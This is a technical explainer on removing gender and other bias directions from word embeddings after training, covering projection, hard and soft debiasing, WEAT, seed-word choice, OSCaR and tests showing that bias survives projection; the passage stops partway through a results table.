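# Removing bias directions from embeddings after training: projection methods and how they fail

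## Embeddings, bias directions and projection

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a token, a word, a text or an image. Embeddings learned from large bodies of text contain the text's stereotypes along with its meanings. In a widely used embedding trained on Google News, for example, "nurse" lies closer to the words for women than to the words for men. Since 2015 researchers have tried to correct such embeddings after training by estimating which direction in the vector space encodes a protected attribute, such as gender or race, and deleting each vector's component along it. The deletion takes one line of linear algebra, but determining whether it removes the stereotype is much harder and depends on how removal is defined.

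### Static words, tokens and hidden states

Word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how word2vec applies this idea. Word2vec trains a simple classifier to distinguish words that occur near "apricot" from words drawn at random, then keeps only the learned weights as the vector for "apricot". GloVe, another common method, starts from counts of how often words occur together. Both produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word, usually 50 to 1,000 numbers long. No single number has a clear meaning, so there is no "gender" entry to set to zero, and one has to find the attribute before removing it.

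A language model also starts from fixed vectors, but they belong to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin describe a table with one row per token, from which the model looks up a row for each token of the input. Each layer then adds information from the surrounding tokens. The resulting vectors, called hidden states, are contextual embeddings. The word "bank" has the same token embedding in a sentence about a pond as in one about loans, but its hidden states differ.

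Editing a static embedding changes everything a system receives about the word, but editing a row of the token table changes only the vector the model starts from, and later layers can bring the attribute back in from neighbouring words. Many models also use the same table at the output to turn the last hidden state into scores for the next token, so an edit there can alter predictions directly. A word may also have no row of its own, because tokenizers split some words into several tokens. Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title that a tokenizer cuts into 27 tokens.

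### Dot product and cosine

To compare two vectors, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. This is the dot product, $v \cdot w = \sum_i v_i w_i$. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same places, but it also grows with their length, and frequent words tend to have long vectors. Dividing by the two lengths removes that effect and gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

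$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example that uses raw counts of how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a word. The vector for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2), for "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. If every vector has length 1, as in much of the work on bias, the dot product equals the cosine.

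### A direction for gender

Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels what the two words share. "He" and "she" share nearly everything except gender, so their difference mostly reflects gender. In the blog post *Rejecting the gender binary*, Schmidt (2015) computed this difference in an embedding trained on about 14 million reviews of university teachers. The words most closely aligned with it included "ditzy", "flighty" and "goddess" on the female side and "jerk" on the male side.

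Researchers already knew that differences between word vectors could solve analogies. For example, king − man + woman gives a vector near "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to the Google News embedding in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). Subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" gave roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man", so the embedding associates men with programming and women with housework.

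The example that made the subject famous is weak evidence of bias. The word nearest to the computed point is usually one of the three input words, so the standard procedure excludes them. It therefore cannot return "doctor" for "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", whatever the vectors contain. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) concluded that the way people had implemented analogies exaggerated some biases and perhaps hid others. They accepted that the vectors contain human biases but doubted that analogies are the right tool for finding them.

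This criticism does not apply to the direction itself, because one can measure along it without using analogies. Let $g$ be the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", scaled to length 1. The gender score of a word $w$ is its projection on $g$, $w \cdot g$. This is the older of the two classic measures of bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues used it to score occupations and found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the female end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. They preferred "she" and "he" to "woman" and "man" because the pronouns are frequent and have fewer other senses ("man" can mean mankind).

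Across occupations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is, and of 0.81 with the same score computed in a GloVe embedding of web text. It therefore agreed considerably better between the two embeddings than with people's ratings. Still, the score captures information that a simple count of neighbouring words would miss. "Male nurse" is a more frequent phrase than "female nurse" because writers mention what is unusual, so such a count would classify nurses as male.

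The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction is now also used beyond static embeddings, to explain what happens inside large language models. It is called the linear representation hypothesis, as described in an explainer by ARI.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

A single pair of words is a noisy instrument. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used whole lists instead, taken from a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) puts the cosine in the place of reaction time. It needs two equally large sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, male and female first names), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (say, career words and family words). The association of one word is

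$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b),$$

and the test statistic is the total association of the words in $X$ minus the total association of the words in $Y$.

A permutation test supplies the p-value. One pools the target words, splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and counts how often a split yields a larger statistic than the real one. (The paper's prose speaks of permuting the attribute words; its formula re-partitions the targets, and the formula is the one to follow.) The effect size is

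$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

Caliskan and colleagues tested names against career and family words, with eight words in each of the four sets, and obtained $d = 1.81$ with a p-value of about 0.001. The sixteen names can be split into two equal sets in 12,870 ways, so this p-value means that only about a dozen splits gave a stronger association than the real one. A harmless comparison, of flowers and insects against pleasant and unpleasant words, gave $d = 1.50$.

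The psychologists' convention that 0.8 is a large effect does not apply to these numbers, which are well above it. The first draft of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, gives the maximum of $d$ as 2. The spread in the denominator comes from words, not human subjects. Dividing by it also makes $d$ independent of scale, so an edit that shrinks every association to a tenth of its size does not change $d$. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect size may be an artifact of how the vectors are distributed in the space, and *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out that a large effect size need not be statistically significant. Anyone who reports WEAT should therefore give the raw statistic and the p-value with $d$.

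A more important limit here is that WEAT, despite using lists of words, still measures along a single direction. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so $s(w,A,B)$ is the dot product of the scaled $w$ with one fixed vector, the average of the scaled $A$ words minus the average of the scaled $B$ words.

### Projection

Deleting a direction takes the gender score and subtracts it back out. If $g$ has length 1, the component of a vector $v$ along $g$ is $(v \cdot g)\,g$, and the orthogonal projection keeps the rest:

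$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g.$$

For example, if $g = (0.6,\,0.8)$ and $v = (2,\,1)$, then $v \cdot g = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and $v' = (2,\,1) - 2\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.8,\,-0.6)$. The new score is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, and $v'$ is the closest vector to $v$ with that score. An oblique projection moves $v$ in a direction that is not parallel to $g$ and generally changes it more.

To delete a subspace of $k$ directions, one subtracts all the components together, $v' = v - \sum_{j=1}^{k}(v \cdot b_j)\,b_j$, where the $b_j$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Deleting one direction and then another that is not orthogonal to it puts back some of the first. Schmidt's code has this flaw because it removes he − she from every word and then removes the original man − woman, which is unlikely to be orthogonal to he − she. Making the directions orthogonal first avoids the problem.

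Schmidt called the operation "vector rejection". In his reviews, it moved "guy" from the 1,826th nearest word to "she" to about the sixth. Bolukbasi and colleagues arrived at the idea independently and credit him with a similar but simpler method. Schmidt removed gender from the whole vocabulary, whereas they wanted "father" to stay male and "queen" to stay female. Their best-known method, hard debiasing, therefore applies the projection only to neutral words, those whose definitions do not involve gender.

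### Why edit finished vectors

One can intervene against a stereotype in the training text, in the training procedure, or in the resulting vectors. Editing the vectors is called post-processing, and its appeal is mostly practical. The GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested came from a corpus of 840 billion tokens, which few users could process again. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated their gender direction from ten word pairs. Once the direction is known, projecting a 300-dimensional vector takes a few hundred multiplications, and anyone who downloads an embedding can do it without the training data.

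Projection can remove only the bias that its user has located, and it can also remove accurate information. Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. Projection cannot separate the stereotype about nurses from the labour statistics about them.

### Three aims that people confuse

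Bolukbasi and colleagues stated one aim geometrically: a neutral word such as "nurse" should be equally close to "he" and to "she". Projection delivers this by construction. If $v'$ has no component along he − she, then

$$v' \cdot \overrightarrow{\text{he}} - v' \cdot \overrightarrow{\text{she}} = v' \cdot (\overrightarrow{\text{he}} - \overrightarrow{\text{she}}) = 0,$$

and if "he" and "she" have the same length, the distances are equal too. The guarantee covers that pair only. The differences between other pairs, such as "Mary" and "John", are not parallel to it, so the edited word may still sit closer to one name than to the other. Nor does it say anything about how neutral words lie relative to one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw this problem and listed it among their goals: in the original embedding "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and no gendered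 word enters into that comparison.

A more demanding aim is to make the attribute impossible to predict from the vectors. Researchers test this with a probe, a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the vectors. They label a set of vectors (by the author's gender, for instance), train the probe on some of them, and compare its accuracy on the rest with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and applies a threshold, while a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can draw curved boundaries. The she–he direction already works as a crude linear probe. Bolukbasi and colleagues labelled a word female if it lay closer to "she" than to "he", and this rule was right for 92% of the words that crowd workers had named as gendered by definition and 89% of the words they had named as stereotypes.

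Equal closeness does not imply that probes fail. Suppose stereotypically female words have the coordinates (1, 1) and stereotypically male words (−1, −1), and an editor treats the first coordinate as the gender direction. After the projection, every word's first coordinate is zero, but the second still separates the two groups perfectly. Even if one probe fails, another might succeed, so later methods aim at guarantees over a whole class of probes. Linear guardedness, for example, requires that no linear predictor beat a constant guess.

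People who deploy a system usually care about whether its decisions are fair. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search engine that ranks the web pages of computer science students. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, the search engine ranks John's higher because the embedding places "computer programmer" closer to male names. Jurafsky and Martin class this as an allocational harm, an unfair distribution of jobs, credit or, in this case, attention.

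Removing the attribute from the vectors may reduce such harms, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent them. A system can receive vectors full of gender information and not use it. A system whose choices are statistically independent of gender can also still treat qualified people unequally. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified, and the system picks 30 people from each group. It then picks at most half of the qualified men but may pick all of the qualified women. The difference between those two proportions is the TPR gap, which cannot be measured without the system's decisions.

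## Estimating a gender direction and removing it from word vectors

Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, estimates the gender direction from ten word pairs, sorts the vocabulary into gendered and neutral words, removes the direction from the neutral words, and then makes the two words of each gendered pair mirror images of each other. Most later variants change one of these steps.

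### Ten word pairs

If the two words of a pair differed only in gender, every pair would give the same difference vector. For example, if "grandmother" were "gal" plus something like "wise", and "grandfather" were "guy" plus the same thing, subtracting one from the other would leave gal − guy. In real embeddings the differences are not parallel, partly because words have several uses. "Man" can also refer to people in general, or be an exclamation ("oh man!") or a verb ("man the station"), and its vector blends all these uses. The difference woman − man therefore contains gender plus whatever separates women from these other senses. "Grandfather" is also a verb, as in "grandfather a regulation". Pairs also carry their own stereotypes, and chance variation in the word counts adds noise.

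Bolukbasi and colleagues tested all ten pairs the same way as she–he, using the crowd workers' 100 words gendered by definition (such as "waitress") and 100 gendered by stereotype (such as "sewing"). Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Words gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
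| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

With 100 words per list, the standard error of these figures is three to four points, so many of the differences may be due to chance, but the two scores of 75% stand out. Mary–John predicts stereotypes well but is mediocre at predicting which words are gendered by definition.

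### One direction from ten differences

To combine the pairs, one computes the mean $\mu_i$ of each pair $D_i$ and collects how far its words lie from that mean:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{w \in D_i} (w-\mu_i)(w-\mu_i)^{\top}.$$

The gender direction $g$ is the top principal component, the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue. The two words in a pair with difference $d_i$ lie at $+d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$ from their mean, so $C = \tfrac14\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}$, and $g$ is the unit vector that maximizes $\sum_i (d_i \cdot g)^2$. This is the direction that the ten differences have most in common. Peculiarities of "man" affect only one term of the sum, although pairs with longer difference vectors count for more.

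In the Google News embedding, the top component accounted for most of the variance of the ten differences, whereas for ten random vectors the variance falls off gradually across components. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used one direction, although their formulas allow a bias subspace $B$ of any dimension $k$.

### Sorting the vocabulary

Few words are gendered by definition, so it is easier to list those and treat the rest as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband" and reviewed the matches by hand. They labeled doubtful cases neutral, such as "vest", which the dictionary defines as a men's undergarment although anyone can wear one. This left 218 gendered words out of 26,377. They then trained a linear classifier on these labels and applied it to the full vocabulary of three million words, which brought the list to 6,449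 gendered words.

The classifier's accuracy was above 99%, but labeling every word neutral would score 99.2%. Its F-score, which combines the share of gendered words it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, was only 0.63. These errors matter because the list determines which words change. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) pointed out in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that if the classifier mistakes a stereotyped word for a gendered one, the word is left unedited. Even the handmade list contains debatable entries, such as "maid", "diva", "ballerina" and "handyman".

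### Neutralising and equalising

Neutralising is the projection from the previous section followed by rescaling to length 1. If $w_B$ is the component of $w$ in the bias subspace, each neutral word becomes

$$w' = \frac{w - w_B}{\|w - w_B\|}.$$

Suppose the gender axis is $(1,0,0)$, "she" is $(1,0,0)$, "he" is $(-1,0,0)$, "nurse" is $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and "engineer" is $(-0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$. "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.6 to "she" and −0.6 to "he", and "engineer" has the reverse. Deleting the first coordinate of "nurse" and "engineer" leaves $(0,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0,\,0.8)$, which rescale to $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. All four similarities are then 0. If "he" and "she" had other vectors that differed only along the gender axis, each edited word would still be equally similar to both.

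Real pairs differ in other ways too, and equalising removes those differences. For a pair (or larger set) $E$ with mean $\mu$, let $\nu = \mu - \mu_B$ be the part of the mean outside the bias subspace. Each word in $E$ becomes

$$w' = \nu + \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_B-\mu_B}{\|w_B-\mu_B\|}.$$

All words in the set now have the same component $\nu$ outside the subspace. Inside the subspace, they lie on opposite sides of zero, at the distance that gives each vector length 1.

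For example, let "female" be $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and "male" be $(0.28,\,0,\,0.96)$. The neutralised "nurse" has similarity 0.6 to "female" and 0 to "male", so it is still closer to "female". The mean is $(0.54,\,0.3,\,0.48)$ and $\nu$ is $(0,\,0.3,\,0.48)$. Equalising moves "female" to about $(0.82,\,0.3,\,0.48)$ and "male" to about $(-0.82,\,0.3,\,0.48)$, which gives "nurse" similarity 0.3 to both. Both words started on the female side of zero, as they do in the Google News embedding. The formula subtracts $\mu_B$ because they would otherwise end up with identical vectors.

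After both steps, every neutral word is equally close to the two members of every equalised pair. For example, "babysit" is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother", though it can still be closer to both than to "guy" and "gal". Equalising also removes legitimate differences between paired words, including the information a language model would need to assign "to grandfather a regulation" a higher probability than "to grandmother a regulation".

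### Soft debiasing

Soft debiasing replaces both steps with a compromise. It looks for one linear map $T$ that keeps the dot products between words nearly unchanged while shrinking the gender component of neutral words:

$$\min_T\; \|(TW)^{\top}(TW) - W^{\top}W\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|(TN)^{\top}(TB)\|_F^2.$$

Here the columns of $W$ are the vectors for all words, the columns of $N$ are the vectors for neutral words, and the columns of $B$ are the bias directions. $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Bolukbasi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2. As $\lambda$ grows, $T$ approaches a map that deletes the gender direction entirely. Because the same $T$ applies to the whole vocabulary, "queen" then loses its gender component too, whereas hard debiasing preserves it.

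### Measuring the result

To measure bias along the direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the absolute cosine between $g$ and the words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c.$$

The exponent $c$ sets the strictness. At $c=1$ the measure is a plain average of absolute cosines, and at $c=0$ it counts every word with any gender component as fully biased. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" reports a DirectBias of 0.08 for 327 occupations at $c=1$ and concludes that many occupations have a substantial gender component. In 300 dimensions, the average absolute cosine between a fixed vector and a random one is about $\sqrt{2/(300\pi)} \approx 0.046$, so the occupations' average is less than twice what chance would produce. The average also hides extreme cases such as "nurse". After neutralising, DirectBias is exactly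 zero for the edited words whatever else remains in their vectors, so it can describe an unedited embedding but cannot test how well neutralising worked.

The main test used a program to find analogies, which were pairs of nearby words whose vector difference was most nearly parallel to she − he. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. Before debiasing, a majority of workers rated 19% of the pairs as stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After hard debiasing, the share was 6%, and appropriate pairs such as ovarian cancer–prostate cancer remained. Soft debiasing reduced the stereotypes less. Scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points.

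Much of the drop from 19% to 6% follows from the algebra. Neutralising two words makes their difference orthogonal to she − he, so the pair can no longer rank high in the search, however stereotyped the words are. Only pairs with a gendered word still can. All nine pairs that a majority still rated as stereotyped, including hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer, diva–superstar and maid–housekeeper, contain a word from the list of 218. The test therefore confirms that the projection worked and shows which stereotyped pairs remain because of the word list, but it cannot show whether "nurse" still resembles other stereotypically female jobs.

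### How much the seed words matter

The words that define the direction are called seed words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to choose them carefully. For embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, projection is equivalent, under certain conditions, to training on a corpus that is unbiased with respect to the seed words. The equivalence does not extend to other words for the same groups.

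Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, chose their seeds by experiment. They took five pairs of pronouns, removed each pair's direction from a GloVe embedding, and measured how close this brought the members of other gendered pairs to each other. Himself–herself worked best. Removing that direction from all words reduced the correlation between the gender association of 62 occupations and the share of men in those jobs in Britain from above 0.5 to 0.18, which was no longer significant. First names changed less. The gap between the original WEAT's male and female names in their association with work and family shrank by only 37.5%.

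In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) tried estimating the gender direction from names. They subtracted the average vector of ten common male names from the average vector of ten common female names. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.809 with the one estimated from ordinary gendered word pairs, an angle of about 36 degrees. To compare the two directions, they ranked occupations by similarity to the male words and again by similarity to the female words, then correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the occupations are in the same order in both rankings.

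| | Tested with gendered pairs | Tested with names |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| Direction from gendered pairs removed | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Direction from names removed | 0.943 | 0.999 |

Each direction worked best on the kind of word used to define it, so a test that reuses the seed words, or words much like them, will overstate how well the edit works.

How seeds are paired also matters. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed sets from 18 earlier papers and tested them on embeddings of small collections of text. With Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs and two and a half months of *New York Times* articles, one principal component dominated, as in the original study. When they paired the same words at random, no component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" all appeared at the same end of the top one. For pairs about social class, such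 as richest–poorest, random pairing instead gave a component that explained more variance than the one from the intended pairs. A large first component therefore does not prove that it encodes the right concept, and researchers have to check the words at its two ends. Even with the correct pairs, the male end of the *Times* axis included "baseball", "pitching" and the surname of a baseball player.

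Dev and Phillips, working with names, subtracted the average of one group from the average of the other. This avoids the pairing problem because the result doesn't depend on how the words are paired, but poor seeds remain a problem. Antoniak and Mimno found two lists in the literature, one of Black and one of white surnames, that both contained "Harris" and "Robinson", and the resulting axis hardly separated the two lists.

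Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to compare several seed sets and document the reasons for their choice. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) offers a practical format, scoring each word against every pairing of a feminine and a masculine seed and reporting the minimum, median and maximum.

Some languages lack the usual seed words. Bengali, for example, uses the same pronoun for men and women, so she − he can't be computed. In *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021) instead used nouns, such as the words for son and daughter in Bengali and for brother and sister in Telugu.

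### One direction or several

The evidence supports using a single direction for binary gender in English. Dev and Phillips found that the first singular value of the gender subspace in a Wikipedia embedding was almost twice the second, and the rest declined slowly. With only ten noisy word pairs, a second component may well reflect the quirks of individual words, and deleting it could remove useful meaning without removing gender.

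The first component captures only what the seed pairs share. Other gender information, such as what distinguishes male from female names, can lie in other directions, as the results with names suggest. Adding more components from the same ten pairs is a poor way to find these directions. One can instead add other kinds of seed words or, as later methods do, train classifiers to find them.

### Editing all words or only neutral ones

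Dev and Phillips dropped the word list and, like Schmidt, projected every word. This makes the edit fully automatic and means that no word is missed through misclassification. On their Wikipedia embedding, it also beat hard debiasing on the ranking test with gendered pairs (0.996 against 0.917), while the two methods scored almost the same on WEAT (1.233 and 1.221, down from 1.623). On a word similarity benchmark, projecting all words lowered the score from 0.637 to 0.627, while hard debiasing lowered it to 0.537. That larger drop does not fit Bolukbasi and colleagues' own results. It may be partly because the equalising formula that Dev and Phillips print differs from the original.

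The objection to editing every word is that some words should have a gender. *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a system for natural language inference, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. "A matriarch sold a watch" implies that a woman sold a watch. The system gave this answer a probability of 97% with unedited GloVe vectors and 16% after projection.

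Dev and Phillips also tried a damped projection, which removes only part of a word's gender component. The amount depends on the word's distance from the gender axis. They write that words far from the axis should change less, but their formulas change these words more. The damped projection scored about the same as the full projection.

### Keeping gender where it belongs

Kaneko and Bollegala tried to preserve legitimate gender information by sorting words into four groups: 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 stereotyped occupations. Instead of a projection, they used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses or re-encodes a vector and then reconstructs the original from the result. Its training objective rewards keeping feminine words recognisably feminine and masculine words recognisably masculine, making neutral and stereotyped words orthogonal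 to the gender direction, and reconstructing the original vectors.

They tested it on SemBias, a set of multiple-choice analogies. Each question has one pair that is gendered by definition (waiter–waitress), one stereotyped pair and two pairs unrelated to gender. The embedding should match he–she with the definitional pair. A smaller subset uses definitional pairs that were not among the training words.

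| | All questions: definitional | All questions: stereotyped | Subset: definitional | Subset: stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1% | 9.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| Autoencoder without gender terms | 82.7% | 8.2% | 62.5% | 17.5% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 8.0% | 65.0% | 15.0% |

Hard debiasing did well overall but badly on the subset, where it chose the stereotyped pair more than twice as often as the unedited embedding. One would expect this from a method that depends on word lists, since it can damage gendered words that the lists miss. The new method avoided that failure, but the third row shows that most of its advantage over unedited vectors came from the autoencoder. The gender terms in the loss added one or two points on most measures. They had little influence on training because the best settings gave each a weight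 of 0.0001, against 1 for reconstruction.

### Removing word frequency first

A word's position in an embedding also depends on how common the word is, and the two words of a seed pair are rarely equally common. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, tested whether this distorts the gender direction. They duplicated the sentences containing "boy" in a training corpus, which made the word more common without changing its contexts, and retrained GloVe. The length of boy − girl changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man − woman, and the angle between boy − girl and the other difference vectors also changed.

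To fix this, they delete one more direction before hard debiasing. They centre the vectors, compute the principal components of the embedding, and try deleting each in turn. After each deletion, they apply hard debiasing to the 500 most male and 500 most female words and use a clustering algorithm to sort these words into two groups. They then choose the component whose deletion makes the groups match gender least. For GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, this was the second component.

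The clustering test selects the component to delete, so a good score on it is not independent evidence that the method works. Wang and colleagues also trained systems for coreference resolution, which decide which noun a pronoun refers to, and compared their F-scores on sentences that match gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. On the harder of two types of sentences, the gap was 29.0 points with unedited vectors, 19.7 with hard debiasing and 7.7 with hard debiasing plus the extra deletion. General accuracy hardly changed.

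Frequency may not be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues skipped the extra step and applied hard debiasing to all words, including gendered ones, the gap was 10.4 points, so most of the improvement over ordinary hard debiasing didn't require that step. They chose the component for its effect on gender clusters, not for its correlation with word frequency. It may encode frequency, as earlier work on dominant components suggests, or it may contain more gender information.

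### Rotating instead of deleting

OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification), by Dev and colleagues, keeps gender in the embedding but stops it from lining up with occupation. The method estimates one direction for gender, $v_1$, and another for occupations, $v_2$, then turns the word vectors until the two directions are at right angles.

The method changes each word only within the plane that contains $v_1$ and $v_2$, and leaves the other 298 dimensions unchanged. Suppose the angle between the two directions is 60 degrees. A word along $v_2$ turns by 30 degrees, which brings it to 90 degrees from $v_1$, and a word along $v_1$ does not move. Words in between turn in proportion, so one at 30 degrees from $v_1$ goes to 45. Beyond $v_2$ the rotation fades, so a word at 120 degrees goes to 135 and a word at 180 degrees stays where it is. The other half of the plane works the same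 way. The map is not linear, because different words turn by different amounts.

Dev and colleagues compared the methods on GloVe vectors. The table's WEAT column measures the stereotyped association between gender and occupations, and should be near zero. The next two columns report the accuracy of inference systems. One gives the share of sentence pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel" that the system correctly labeled neutral, and the other gives the share of valid gendered inferences, such as from "lady" to "woman", that it got right. The last column measures how strongly male and female names remain associated with gender. Higher values mean the method preserved more of this information.

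| | WEAT, occupations | Neutral pairs correct | Gendered inferences correct | Gender of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.768 | 29.6% | 96.7% | 1.874 |
| Projection of all words | 0.618 | 39.7% | 86.5% | 1.389 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.241 | 32.7% | 89.1% | 0.822 |
| OSCaR | 0.235 | 41.4% | 91.1% | 1.543 |

OSCaR kept more legitimate gender information than plain projection and reduced occupational bias at least as much. It had some advantage in the WEAT column because Dev and colleagues had fitted it to occupations, though not the ones in the test. On stereotypes about work and home or mathematics and art, it did no better than projection. With every method, the inference system still got most of the neutral pairs wrong.

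The rotation also suits fewer purposes than projection. One has to name the second concept in advance and repeat the procedure for each association. The rotation never moves two points in the plane to the same place, so one can reverse it exactly. It therefore destroys no information about gender and is unsuitable for stopping a classifier from predicting gender. *VERB* (2021), which describes a tool for visualising such edits, also notes that OSCaR makes the two concepts orthogonal as a whole without removing every association between them.

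### Attributes with more than two groups

Race and religion have more than two groups and few natural word pairs, but researchers can compare two groups at a time, using names as seeds. Dev and Phillips did this for European-American and African-American names, finding the direction with half of the names and testing it on the other half. Removing the direction lowered the WEAT score for pleasant and unpleasant words from 1.803 to 0.425. For names typical of younger and older people, the score fell only from 0.915 to 0.704.

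Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, handled all groups together by replacing the pairs with sets of one word per group, such as "christian", "jew" and "muslim". They subtracted each set's mean from its words and took the top $k$ principal components of the results. Neutralising and equalising then work as before. The choice of $k$ matters more here than for binary gender because three words generally differ from their mean in two dimensions, so deleting one direction cannot remove all the differences between three groups.

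Manzini and colleagues measured the effect by averaging the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between words for the groups and words for stereotypes. Values nearer to 1 mean a weaker association.

| | Unedited | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All the changes were statistically significant, but the measure has a serious gap because it does not compare the groups. If "mosque" has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with "violent" and "church" has one of 0.1, the average cosine distance is 0.8. If an edit changes both similarities to 0.2, the difference between the religions disappears, but the average distance is still 0.8. Conversely, the score improves if all groups move away from the stereotype words by the same amount, even though the difference between them stays the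 same.

Deleting more directions helped only a little. Manzini and colleagues measured how strongly each profession was originally associated with "muslim" and correlated this with the number of its neighbours that had the same association. The correlation was 0.86 in the unedited embedding, 0.77 after they deleted one direction and 0.71 after three. For "jew", deleting one direction raised the correlation slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80. They also warn that their word lists come from studies of US stereotypes and may not fit other countries.

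## What clustering, neighbours and classifiers still recover

Neutralising makes "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she", but "nurse" may still be close to other stereotypically female words. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that words with the same gender stereotype usually do remain close to each other, and many later papers repeat their tests.

### Tests on edited vectors

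Gonen and Goldberg compared the hard-debiased Google News vectors with the originals for 26,189 words, excluding words that are gendered by definition. Hard debiasing removes a word's gender score, so they labelled each word by its score in the original embedding. Each test measures how much information about that score remains in the edited vectors.

"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) used k-means to sort the 500 most female and 500 most male words into two groups. K-means groups vectors by closeness, without using the gender labels. It misplaced one of the 1,000 words before the gender direction was removed and 75 afterward. Random sorting would misplace about half.

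The neighbour test measures a word's "bias by neighbours" by counting the male-leaning and female-leaning words among its nearest neighbours. After debiasing, "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The test then correlates this measure with the original bias score, once for the whole vocabulary and once for occupations.

The classifier test used the 5,000 most biased words, 1,000 for training and the other 4,000 for testing. The classifier was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, a nonlinear probe that labels a word mainly by the training words near it.

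They ran everything a second time on GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe whose training pushes gender information into one coordinate.

| | Google News, unedited | Google News, hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the matching cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Old score and neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
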